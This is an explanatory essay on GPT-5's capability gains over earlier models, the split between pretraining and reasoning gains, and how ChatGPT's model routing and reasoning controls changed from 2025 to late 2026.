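A modest gain over o3 is the explanation that best fits the reports from people who chose Thinking, and it also fits the scores. CSET noted that GPT-5 at high effort led rival models by only a few percentage points on most benchmarks and trailed on some, and found only a modest improvement over o3 and GPT-4.5.

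The critics' best reply to Mowshowitz is that a broken router can make a good model look bad, but it can't lower a score that OpenAI or an independent tester measured without a router. Marcus's comparison with Grok 4 and CSET's comparison with o3 would still hold even if every ChatGPT user had received the thinking model from launch.

Mowshowitz accepted that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but he objected to the comparison because only four months separated o3 from GPT-5, whereas almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He argued that if OpenAI had never released GPT-4o, o1 or o3, people would have seen all the improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at once. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, made a similar point in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025). He also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had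 considered calling o1 or o3 GPT-5.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball went further. He thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. When Peter Gostev tried to compare a 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models, he had trouble finding any interesting task the older model could do. His examples were mostly code and drawings, where recent models had improved a great deal, so they don't refute Newport's view that progress had become narrower.

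Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that informed people saw such different rates of progress because they were looking at different kinds of models. AI at any given speed and price keeps improving, but the improvement looks faster among models that reason for longer and cost more. OpenAI's own tests fit this explanation, since the thinking model reduced factual errors more relative to o3 than the fast model did relative to GPT-4o. A free user and a Pro subscriber could therefore disagree about the pace of progress and both describe their own experience correctly.

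### Measurements after August 2025

Later events can help answer Newport's question about the near future. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A time horizon of one hour doesn't mean that a model can work for only an hour, or that it succeeds at every shorter task.

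On METR's tasks, which come mostly from software and research, progress did not stall at GPT-5 or after it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than six months before GPT-5, and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even with the full reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be 171 minutes, nearly three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, half a year after GPT-5's release.

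The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Epoch AI's table of models and its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Scores differ slightly between editions of the index.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
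| GPT-5 nano, high effort | August 2025 | 140.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extra-high effort | March 2026 | 149.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The score rose by about 8 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, or 12 points a year. That is a little below the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the best models since September 2024, which fits the view that GPT-5 was an ordinary step. The top score rose by another 17 points over the next 13 months, or about 16 a year. By this measure, anyone who concluded in August 2025 that the best models would stay about as good as GPT-5 for a while was wrong.

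The smaller models also improved. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, scored close to o1 at high effort, eight months after o1 came out. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini scored almost as high as the full GPT-5. These comparisons are approximate, because Epoch AI gives a range of 136 to 146 for GPT-5 nano and 146 to 155 for GPT-5.4 mini.

The measurements don't settle all of the critics' claims. A higher index score doesn't show that companies find a model more useful, which was Marcus's complaint in Newport's article. It also doesn't show that models can generalise in the way Marcus thinks AGI requires, because a model can improve across a set of benchmarks and still fail on unfamiliar problems.

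Both measures also describe models under favourable conditions. METR lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps, and Epoch AI's table lists the small models at high or extra-high effort. A free user whose question went to gpt-5-main in August 2025 got neither, so GPT-5's score of 150 is a poor guide to the answer that person received.

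## Separating pretraining gains from reasoning gains in GPT-5

Capability scores rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and kept rising afterward, but the scores alone don't show why. OpenAI could have raised them by pretraining a better base model (the model as it stands when pretraining ends), adding more reinforcement learning for reasoning, or letting the finished model use more computation on each answer. Newport's argument that progress was running out depended mainly on how much pretraining could still improve models, so it matters how much of GPT-5's improvement came from pretraining.

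Written as a formula, the improvement to explain is

S(new base, new RL, long reasoning) − S(old base, no RL, no reasoning)

where S is a model's score on some test and RL is reinforcement learning for reasoning. The question is how many of those points belong to each of the three changes.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o both suit the right-hand side because neither had a reasoning stage, but o3 doesn't because it already had much of the gain from reasoning. The starting point also affects how large the improvement looks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a major leap over GPT-4 on benchmarks. The split between pretraining and reasoning gains can also differ between tests, since remembering an obscure fact and solving a contest problem draw on different parts of training.

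### Why people read GPT-5 as a test of larger pretraining

Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to match the hundredfold increases between earlier GPT generations. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of FLOP it uses.

News reports in the autumn of 2024 had already said that larger pretraining runs were no longer yielding worthwhile gains, and the reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it. GPT-5 then looked like the deciding case, but that reading depends on the assumption that OpenAI had built a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4. If a model that large was only slightly better than o3, the method that had produced GPT-3 and GPT-4 was failing.

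OpenAI almost certainly had not done a training run 100 times larger than GPT-4's, because it lacked the spare chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a higher estimate. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 over about three months on about 25,000 older chips, each about a third as good as those in general use in 2025. A run 100 times larger would need about 800,000 of the newer chips for the same period, which is more than OpenAI owned. Even on the lower estimate, OpenAI would have had to divert a large part of its chips from ChatGPT and its own experiments.

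### Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what the old pattern would have required. Epoch thinks the true figure is probably below 10^26. If the median is right, GPT-5 is the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-5's training compute, so the argument that it used less than GPT-4.5 rests on the company's incentives and means. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training, which is everything done to a model afterwards. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training productively, and Epoch AI estimates that these let a developer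 cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance.

Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain would perform as well overall after the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies with the benchmark.

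That explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Someone also has to create the tasks, and finding a recipe that works takes many experiments. Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its models at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a small model to imitate it.

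Estimates like these have wide margins of error. Even though comments from Anthropic gave some idea of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost, Epoch AI could only place its training compute between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. The estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 therefore deserves less weight than the conclusion that GPT-4.5 used more, which Epoch AI considers "very likely".

The estimate also covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. According to the projections Epoch AI used, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear what counts as part of the final run. Epoch AI asks whether a large model's training should count towards a smaller model's total if the large model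 writes some of the smaller one's training text.

Counting FLOP also understates reinforcement learning's share of training costs. Epoch AI assumes, when estimating other developers' training costs, that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning yields half the FLOP of an hour of pretraining for the same cost.

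### What a disappointing GPT-5 could show

If Epoch AI is right, people who treated GPT-5 as a test of larger pretraining were judging a model that didn't have it. A small gain over o3 would show how much OpenAI had achieved in a few months by post-training a modest base model, but it would be almost no evidence of what a 10^27 FLOP training run would yield. A large gain wouldn't have shown that larger pretraining works, either.

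OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, from the API instead of building on it. This shows that the company expected more from a dollar spent on reinforcement learning in 2025 than from one spent on pretraining. It is also some evidence that scaling up pretraining had become less effective, which would fit GPT-4.5's price and scores. But pretraining could have been the worse investment for a year or two and still worked as well as before, because reinforcement learning had started from such a small base that multiplying it cost little.

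Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when each equal step in performance requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Pretraining already had log-linear returns, and McGrew expected reasoning to have them too once developers had used up the easy gains.

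In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) make the stronger claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all its gains over 18 months came from post-training. If so, none of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from a new base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Kourabi and Patel also describe OpenAI feeding data from many projects into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model that entered reinforcement learning for GPT-5 could therefore have been much better than the 2024 GPT-4o base, even without a new pretraining run.

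### The forecast for GPT-6 and what happened

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total compute only while it uses much less than pretraining. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1, tripling reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 1.3, or 18%. If both use 1 unit, tripling reinforcement learning doubles the total from 2 to 4. Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning was growing so fast that the period of small increases could last little more than another year. After that, any large improvement would need a large increase in total compute, and OpenAI was building the data centres to supply it.

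The first sign of a change came in April 2026 with GPT-5.5, which *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, called OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5. OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia had both said that OpenAI trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Kan and colleagues maintain that only the reinforcement learning, not the pretraining, reached that scale. Their account comes from outside OpenAI, but it shows how an accurate statement about "training" can mislead readers about pretraining.

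GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said it trained the model in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman said this was the company's first training run on that many GPUs, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

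If "largest" refers to compute, Astra used more than GPT-4.5 and Epoch AI's forecast was right. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a FLOP figure, and the number of chips isn't enough to calculate one, since 100,000 GPUs do three times as much computation in 90 days as in 30. You had told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and OpenAI hasn't said enough about Astra to settle whether he was right.

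Astra's high scores don't settle the argument about pretraining either. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". People blamed pretraining for GPT-5's modest gain, though OpenAI had probably not scaled it up, and they could just as easily credit pretraining for a gain in Astra that came partly from elsewhere.

### Four models that would answer the question

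A direct experiment would need an old and a new base model, each in a version with reasoning and a version without. All four would take the same test. With invented scores, the results might be:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 60 |
| New base model | 44 | 68 |

The total improvement is 28 points, from 40 to 68. If we change the base model first, the score rises by 4 points to 44, and adding reasoning then contributes 24. If we add reasoning first, it contributes 20 points, and the new base model then contributes 8. Both calculations use the same four scores correctly, but the new base model accounts for 14% of the gain in the first and 29% in the second.

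They differ because the new base helps more when the model reasons. Of the 28 points, 4 come from the new base alone, 20 from reasoning alone, and the last 4 appear only when a model has both. Splitting those last 4 evenly gives 6 points to the base and 22 to reasoning, but the even split is a convention, since the experiment doesn't show that either change alone produced them.

There is good reason to expect such an overlap. If a problem takes ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a better base raises per-step accuracy to 97%, the model will solve it about 74% of the time. A 2-point gain on each step becomes a 14-point gain on the whole problem, so a tester who asked only one-step questions would conclude that the new base had barely helped.

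OpenAI seems to plan on this basis. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a summary of a launch-day interview, reports that the company treats pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute as multiplying one another's effects. In the example, the new base multiplies the score without reasoning by 1.1, and reasoning multiplies the old base's score by 1.5. If these effects multiply, the combined score should be 40 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 66, close to the 68 in the table. In that case, there is no unique answer to how many points came from each, but there is still one to how much worse GPT-5 would have been without one of them.

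Separating the two gains requires all four scores. If only the 40 and the 68 were known, the other two scores could be swapped, with 60 for the new base without reasoning and 44 for the old base with reasoning. The new base would then add 20 or 24 points and reasoning only 4 or 8, so the same 28-point improvement would come mostly from the new base rather than from reasoning.

A fair version would also hold everything else constant, giving both base models the same reinforcement learning, assistant training and tools. The "with reasoning" condition combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers. To separate them, the experimenters would have to test the models at several answer lengths, with and without reinforcement learning.

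### Why public comparisons don't fill the table

DeepSeek's R1 work supplies one row of such a table, for a different base model, because DeepSeek tested the same pretrained model before and after reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-5. Each comparison available to the public changes something other than the thing of interest:

| Comparison | What may differ |
|---|---|
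| GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 | size of the base, architecture, later training |
| GPT-4o with gpt-5-main | base, later training |
| gpt-5-main with gpt-5-thinking | reinforcement learning, length of reasoning, possibly the base |
| o3 with gpt-5-thinking | amount and kind of reinforcement learning, length of reasoning, possibly the base |
| GPT-5 at minimal effort with GPT-5 at high effort | length of reasoning only |
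| GPT-4o with GPT-5 at high effort | everything |

OpenAI has not disclosed whether gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, the two models inside ChatGPT, share a base model. They look like the bottom row of the experiment because both belong to GPT-5 and only gpt-5-thinking reasons. If their base models differ, though, the performance gap between them includes a difference in pretraining.

Comparing effort levels avoids this problem, because the same model answers every time. The 44 and 68 in the invented table match the index scores that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 at minimal and high effort. But they don't fill the bottom row, because at minimal effort GPT-5 keeps everything it learned through reinforcement learning and only reasons less before answering. The 24-point difference is what longer reasoning adds to a model that OpenAI had already trained to reason. Without that training, GPT-5 might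 score below 44, in which case the comparison understates what reasoning contributed, or above 44, because a model trained to think at length could be bad at answering immediately.

A difference in scores between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the fast models of two generations, doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in their base models, because OpenAI changed much of the later training, including the rewards that reduced flattery.

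ChatGPT's router then gave anyone on the default setting a mix of answers with and without reasoning. If the chance of reasoning were one in three, as in the otter example, their answers would average 52 on the invented scores. Someone who had always used the old reasoning model would see the average fall from 60 to 52, even though the new base model scored higher than the old one both with and without reasoning.

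### Ord's attempt to divide the gains

The most detailed attempt using public data is a series of essays by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the effect of reinforcement learning on a model's skill from the effect of the longer answers that this training makes possible.

His method plots the score against the number of reasoning tokens. The reasoning model's results at different lengths form a line, and the base model is a point a little below it. The vertical distance from the point to the line shows how much better the reasoning model does with the same number of tokens, and the rise along the line shows how much it gains by using more. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord recalls an example from the earlier work in which the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens,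 and this added much more to its score than the improvement at equal length.

This result comes from the first generation of reasoning models, and it has the same problem as the four-cell table. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens. Without that training, the base model might ramble or repeat its mistakes if it were given 30 times as many tokens. Whether most of the gain is credited to training or to longer answers therefore depends on which is counted first. Ord recognises that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the longer answers. His division is still useful for estimating costs, because a company pays for training once and for tokens every time someone asks a question.

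In the later essay, from October 2025, Ord compared how fast scores rise with each kind of compute. He used the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. According to his reading, 100 times more inference-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, and 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He treats the second slope as half the first. In the middle of the range, this gives approximately

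score = constant + 30 × log₁₀(I) + 15 × log₁₀(R)

where I is the inference-time compute and R the compute used for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in R adds 15 points. So does multiplying I by the square root of 10, about 3.2. To gain 60 points, a developer could multiply the inference-time compute by 100 or the reinforcement learning by 10,000. Ord states the same exchange rate in a preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*.

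The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to small differences in how the graphs are read. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points for each factor of ten, not 15, and at that rate 60 points would take about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning. Ord also looked at a graph covering o1 and o3, in which 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which implies a factor of about 7,400. All three figures support his view that reinforcement learning is much the less efficient way to raise a score, but the exact rate is uncertain.

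For GPT-5, Ord relied on OpenAI's graphs of scores against tokens. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. His formula would predict this if OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement learning for GPT-5 as for o3.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Ord's explanation is correct. A better base model, better training tasks or a reward for concise reasoning could each produce the same threefold saving, so the comparison is consistent with Ord's explanation but doesn't favour it over the others. If Kourabi and Patel are right about the shared base, that rules out a better base, one of the main alternatives, but the effect of the later training's quality still can't be separated from the effect of its quantity.

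Ord also tried to express the gains from reinforcement learning in GPT generations. He took from earlier studies an estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, it would have to increase about a millionfold to match one generation of improvement. He thought the industry had already achieved roughly that increase by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. His figures imply that reinforcement learning had contributed about as much as one step in the old GPT series, which would be a substantial part of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, this result multiplies several rough estimates, so an error in any of them would affect it.

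A small share of training compute can produce a large share of the improvement. In one of Ord's examples, reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3. This raises total training compute by only 9%, but improves performance as much as tripling the length of every answer would. So even if pretraining took most of GPT-5's training compute, it may not have caused most of the gain.

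### Objections to the division

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account, including the observation that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning. But it questions the exchange rate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, each line has few points, and outsiders can't see training details that might affect the slope.

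The slope can also change. In a study that Epoch AI cites, an improved training method raised scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the group-comparison method DeepSeek used for R1. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Still, if the 15 in the formula became 30, reinforcement learning would be as productive as inference-time compute, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. OpenAI had little reason to make early reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so graphs from o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to GPT-5.

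According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference-time compute. Gains on those tasks therefore can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

Gains from reasoning can also become gains from training. A developer can have a reasoning model spend millions of tokens solving hard problems, use a program to keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. That model may then reach the same answers with much less work. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Researchers would attribute o4-mini's score to long reasoning but much more of GPT-5.2's to training. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference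 came from training on reasoning models' solutions, but if gpt-5-main learned from such solutions, then even GPT-5's fast answers include some of the gains from reasoning.

Epoch AI also mentions evidence for gains from pretraining. Models have rapidly improved at solving problems immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. This trend doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning, and it may depend partly on larger models. Ord's graphs compare models mainly by the length of their reasoning, so they could easily fail to show this kind of improvement in the base model.

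## From automatic routing to user-chosen reasoning, December 2025 to late 2026

ChatGPT's router had mixed answers with and without reasoning under one name. OpenAI removed it for free accounts in December 2025, four months after GPT-5 launched, and for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. By then users set the amount of reasoning themselves, within limits that depended on what they paid.

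### The withdrawal of 11 December 2025

On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in three versions: Instant (the fast model), Thinking (the reasoning model) and Pro. At the end of the announcement, OpenAI said it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for users on the Free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription. Their messages would go to Instant by default, and to use reasoning they would have to select Thinking from a tools menu in the message box.

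OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the notice. The change removed the option of letting ChatGPT decide, and the notice mentions no new option. It says free users can "still" choose Thinking, which they could already do.

WIRED spotted the notice and reported two further explanations, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises. OpenAI said user feedback indicated that people on the Free and Go plans preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question.

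The source's claim is plausible, but it comes from one person, and The Decoder gives no figure for the loss. GPT-5's launch also brought the removal of GPT-4o, new usage limits and a cooler tone, any of which could have driven people away. OpenAI could have isolated the router's effect by switching it off for a random group of accounts and counting how often those people came back, but The Decoder doesn't mention such a test.

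Many commentators suspected that the real reason was money. Gizmodo presented the change as cost-cutting and thought OpenAI was betting that people wouldn't notice. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money quickly and that messages to reasoning models cost more. These are reasonable inferences from OpenAI's finances, but neither outlet quotes anyone at the company confirming them.

Cost and lost users are compatible explanations. Under the routing rule described earlier, the thinking model should answer only when its expected advantage is worth the extra delay and computation. If users are impatient enough and the budget is tight enough, almost no message from a free account justifies reasoning, and the company has little reason to keep the router on.

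Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router in December. OpenAI told WIRED that it might bring automatic switching back for free users once the technology improved.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people stopped getting reasoning, but Altman's figures from August 2025 allow a rough estimate. At the 7% he gave, 7 million of every 100 million people using free accounts on a given day would have used a reasoning model. If the share fell back to its level before GPT-5, fewer than 1 million would still be using one. The actual drop may have been smaller, since some people had presumably learned from using the router that reasoning was worth choosing.

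The Decoder reported that users also lost the router's special handling of conversations with signs of distress, although OpenAI had already been sending most of those to the fast model since October. OpenAI defended the December change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety tests.

### The same setting with less reasoning

Paying users could still choose GPT-5.2 Thinking and set how long it reasoned, but on 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time at the Light and Standard levels because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened Extended, the level for people who wanted more reasoning. It shortened Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

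All of these changes appear in one release-notes entry, dated 4 February. For more than three weeks, users who selected Extended got less reasoning than before, although the model's name and the level's label were the same. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on 20 January and again on 5 February could have seen better answers and concluded that OpenAI had improved the model.

Model retirements made such comparisons even harder. On 13 February, OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o and o4-mini. Six months after the launch, ordinary users could no longer repeat an August test in ChatGPT, although OpenAI left the API unchanged. The company later said that it generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. Anyone comparing today's ChatGPT with last year's must therefore rely on saved answers, API access to the old model,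 or memory.

### Menus organised by amount of reasoning

On 17 March OpenAI simplified the menu for paying accounts to Instant, Thinking and Pro. Automatic switching remained as a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", which users reached by clicking Configure. OpenAI turned it on for people whose last chat had used Auto and left everyone else to turn it on themselves.

In mid-March, Instant used GPT-5.3 and Thinking used GPT-5.4, a difference the short labels didn't show. A subscriber who asked the same question with each setting changed both the model version and the amount of reasoning, so they couldn't tell from the answers how much the extra reasoning had contributed.

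The model behind "Thinking" also depended on the user's plan, so two people who said they had turned it on could be describing different models. From 18 March, Free and Go users who selected it got GPT-5.4 mini, while Plus subscribers got the full GPT-5.4 Thinking and dropped to the mini version only after reaching a usage limit.

In May, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone. OpenAI described a menu of GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the version numbers matched again. Until July, however, people who reached the GPT-5.5 Instant usage limit continued with a smaller model that had a lower version number, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the menu.

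On 10 June OpenAI replaced most of the model names on Plus and Pro with amounts of reasoning:

| Before 10 June | From 10 June |
|---|---|
| Instant | Instant |
| Thinking, Light | removed |
| Thinking, Standard | Medium |
| Thinking, Extended | High |
| Thinking, Heavy | Extra High (Pro subscribers only) |
| Pro, Standard and Extended | unchanged (Pro subscribers only) |

Users could choose whether Instant switched automatically to Medium, the next level up, when a question needed more reasoning. They had to choose High or any higher level themselves.

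### The slider and the Think button

OpenAI changed the controls again in August 2026. Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a slider for choosing how much thought went into each response. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had made the instant and thinking modes more similar in tone and behaviour, so that moving the slider up should feel like giving the same model more time. Previously, more thinking could feel like switching to another model with a different style.

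This resembles the single model that OpenAI promised when it launched GPT-5, except that the user has to use the slider to decide when the model should think for a long time. In his February 2025 roadmap, Altman said the system would determine this automatically.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go accounts, and later gave them unlimited text chats, subject to rules against abuse. It also gave them a Think button, which it described as giving Luna more time to work through harder questions. OpenAI's picture of the button shows a box headed "Get smarter answers", with options to turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to Plus.

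Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free plan, describes Luna as the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family and says free accounts have a single reasoning mode and no slider. Unlimited chats suggest that OpenAI was not simply trying to spend less on free users. But a small model makes each message cheaper, so the company may have replaced a limit on the number of messages with a limit on the quality of the model. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in February, which gave it another reason to want free users to use ChatGPT often.

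According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, the Think button is in the message box in a desktop browser, but phone users have to open the "+" menu and select "Think harder".

On 14 September OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro as well. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. The high cost of serving free users can't explain this second withdrawal, because Plus and Pro users were paying subscribers. The slider may have made automatic switching seem redundant, or subscribers may have had the same complaints about waiting.

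At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI told paid users that a phrase such as "think hard about this" would make ChatGPT reason. It now warns that on Plus and Pro, Instant doesn't move to a higher level for complex requests or when a user asks it to "think harder." Someone who learned the phrase in 2025 and still types it may believe that it works.

ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically, and can switch models for safety purposes. Since April it has also had a feature called Fast answers for common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls. If ChatGPT already has a high-confidence answer and the question doesn't call for a personal response, it gives that answer quickly, without using past chats. The feature is on by default on all plans, but users can turn it off. According to OpenAI, a subscriber who reaches a Thinking limit may continue with "another available model".

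### What each account got at the end of November 2026

GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October, a month after OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra. The release gave different models to different plans. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 November record no later change to the defaults for ordinary chat:

| Account and place | Model | Who sets the amount of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go, default chat | GPT-6 Luna, according to the release notes | OpenAI |
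| Free and Go, with Think | Luna | the user, with one longer mode |
| Plus and Pro, chat | GPT-6 Sol | the user, with a slider |
| Pro level, on eligible plans | GPT-6 Astra | the user, by choosing the Pro level |
| Plus and Pro, Work and Codex on desktop | GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, in preview | the user, through separate controls |

OpenAI's pages give different models for the first row. The release notes list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go accounts from 8 October, while the help pages list GPT-5.6 Luna. One of those help pages lists GPT-6 Sol for subscribers in the same list, so it can't simply predate GPT-6. OpenAI may have updated one line and missed another, or the rollout to free accounts may have taken longer than planned. Either way, free users get a Luna model and subscribers get Sol.

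When OpenAI moved existing subscribers to GPT-6, it kept the reasoning level each had already selected, so they have no single default. Two colleagues on the same plan could therefore be using different levels after the upgrade, such as Instant for one who had left the slider there in August and High for one who had once chosen it. The level may also differ for companies, because OpenAI notes that some Enterprise customers still see the older menu.

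The last row of the table shows a difference between ChatGPT's modes that did not exist in August 2025. Work is the mode for long tasks, such as preparing a report from several files, and Codex is the mode for software development. On 17 November, OpenAI added GPT-6.2 to both but did not change the choices in ordinary chat. A subscriber who judged "the new ChatGPT" from the chat window that week was not using the newest models.

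### How much the setting still matters

Judgments of ChatGPT still depend on the reasoning setting, but a careful user can now control for it more easily. In August 2025, people who posted a bad answer online often didn't know which model had produced it. In November 2026, a subscriber could report "GPT-6 Sol at High", and another subscriber with access to that level could repeat the test. Most casual reports will still leave out the model and level.

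The gap between plans also varies with the kind of question. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI tested the new models on prompts about finance, medicine and law that required precise facts. The share of answers with at least one factual error was about 62% lower for Luna and about 68% lower for Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant.

For every 100 answers with an error from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give about 38 on the same prompts and Sol about 32. On this test, a free user who moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna, the free default, therefore got about nine-tenths of the improvement that Sol offered (62 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.91).

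That result doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of work. OpenAI ran the test itself and attributes Sol's gains partly to better use of sources, which helps with dates, figures and rules. A long mathematical problem depends more on getting many steps right in a row. In the GPT-5 tests, reasoning helped a great deal on contest problems but very little on some matters of judgment. The comparison also changes the model without isolating the amount of reasoning, so it doesn't show how much either Luna or Sol would improve if a user gave it more time.

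### When the software around the model moves the score

Using the same model and reasoning effort doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the software around a model, which testers call a harness, also affects its results. A language model only reads and writes text, so on a task with many moves the harness has to show it the current situation, carry out the model's move, and control how much of the earlier history the model sees next time.

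That last decision matters on long tasks. For example, a model might discover on the fifth move of a puzzle that red tiles end the game. If the harness has dropped that discovery by move 200, the model may step on a red tile again, but it would avoid the tile if the harness kept a short summary of what it had learned. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works out, but the model can later see only what the harness keeps.

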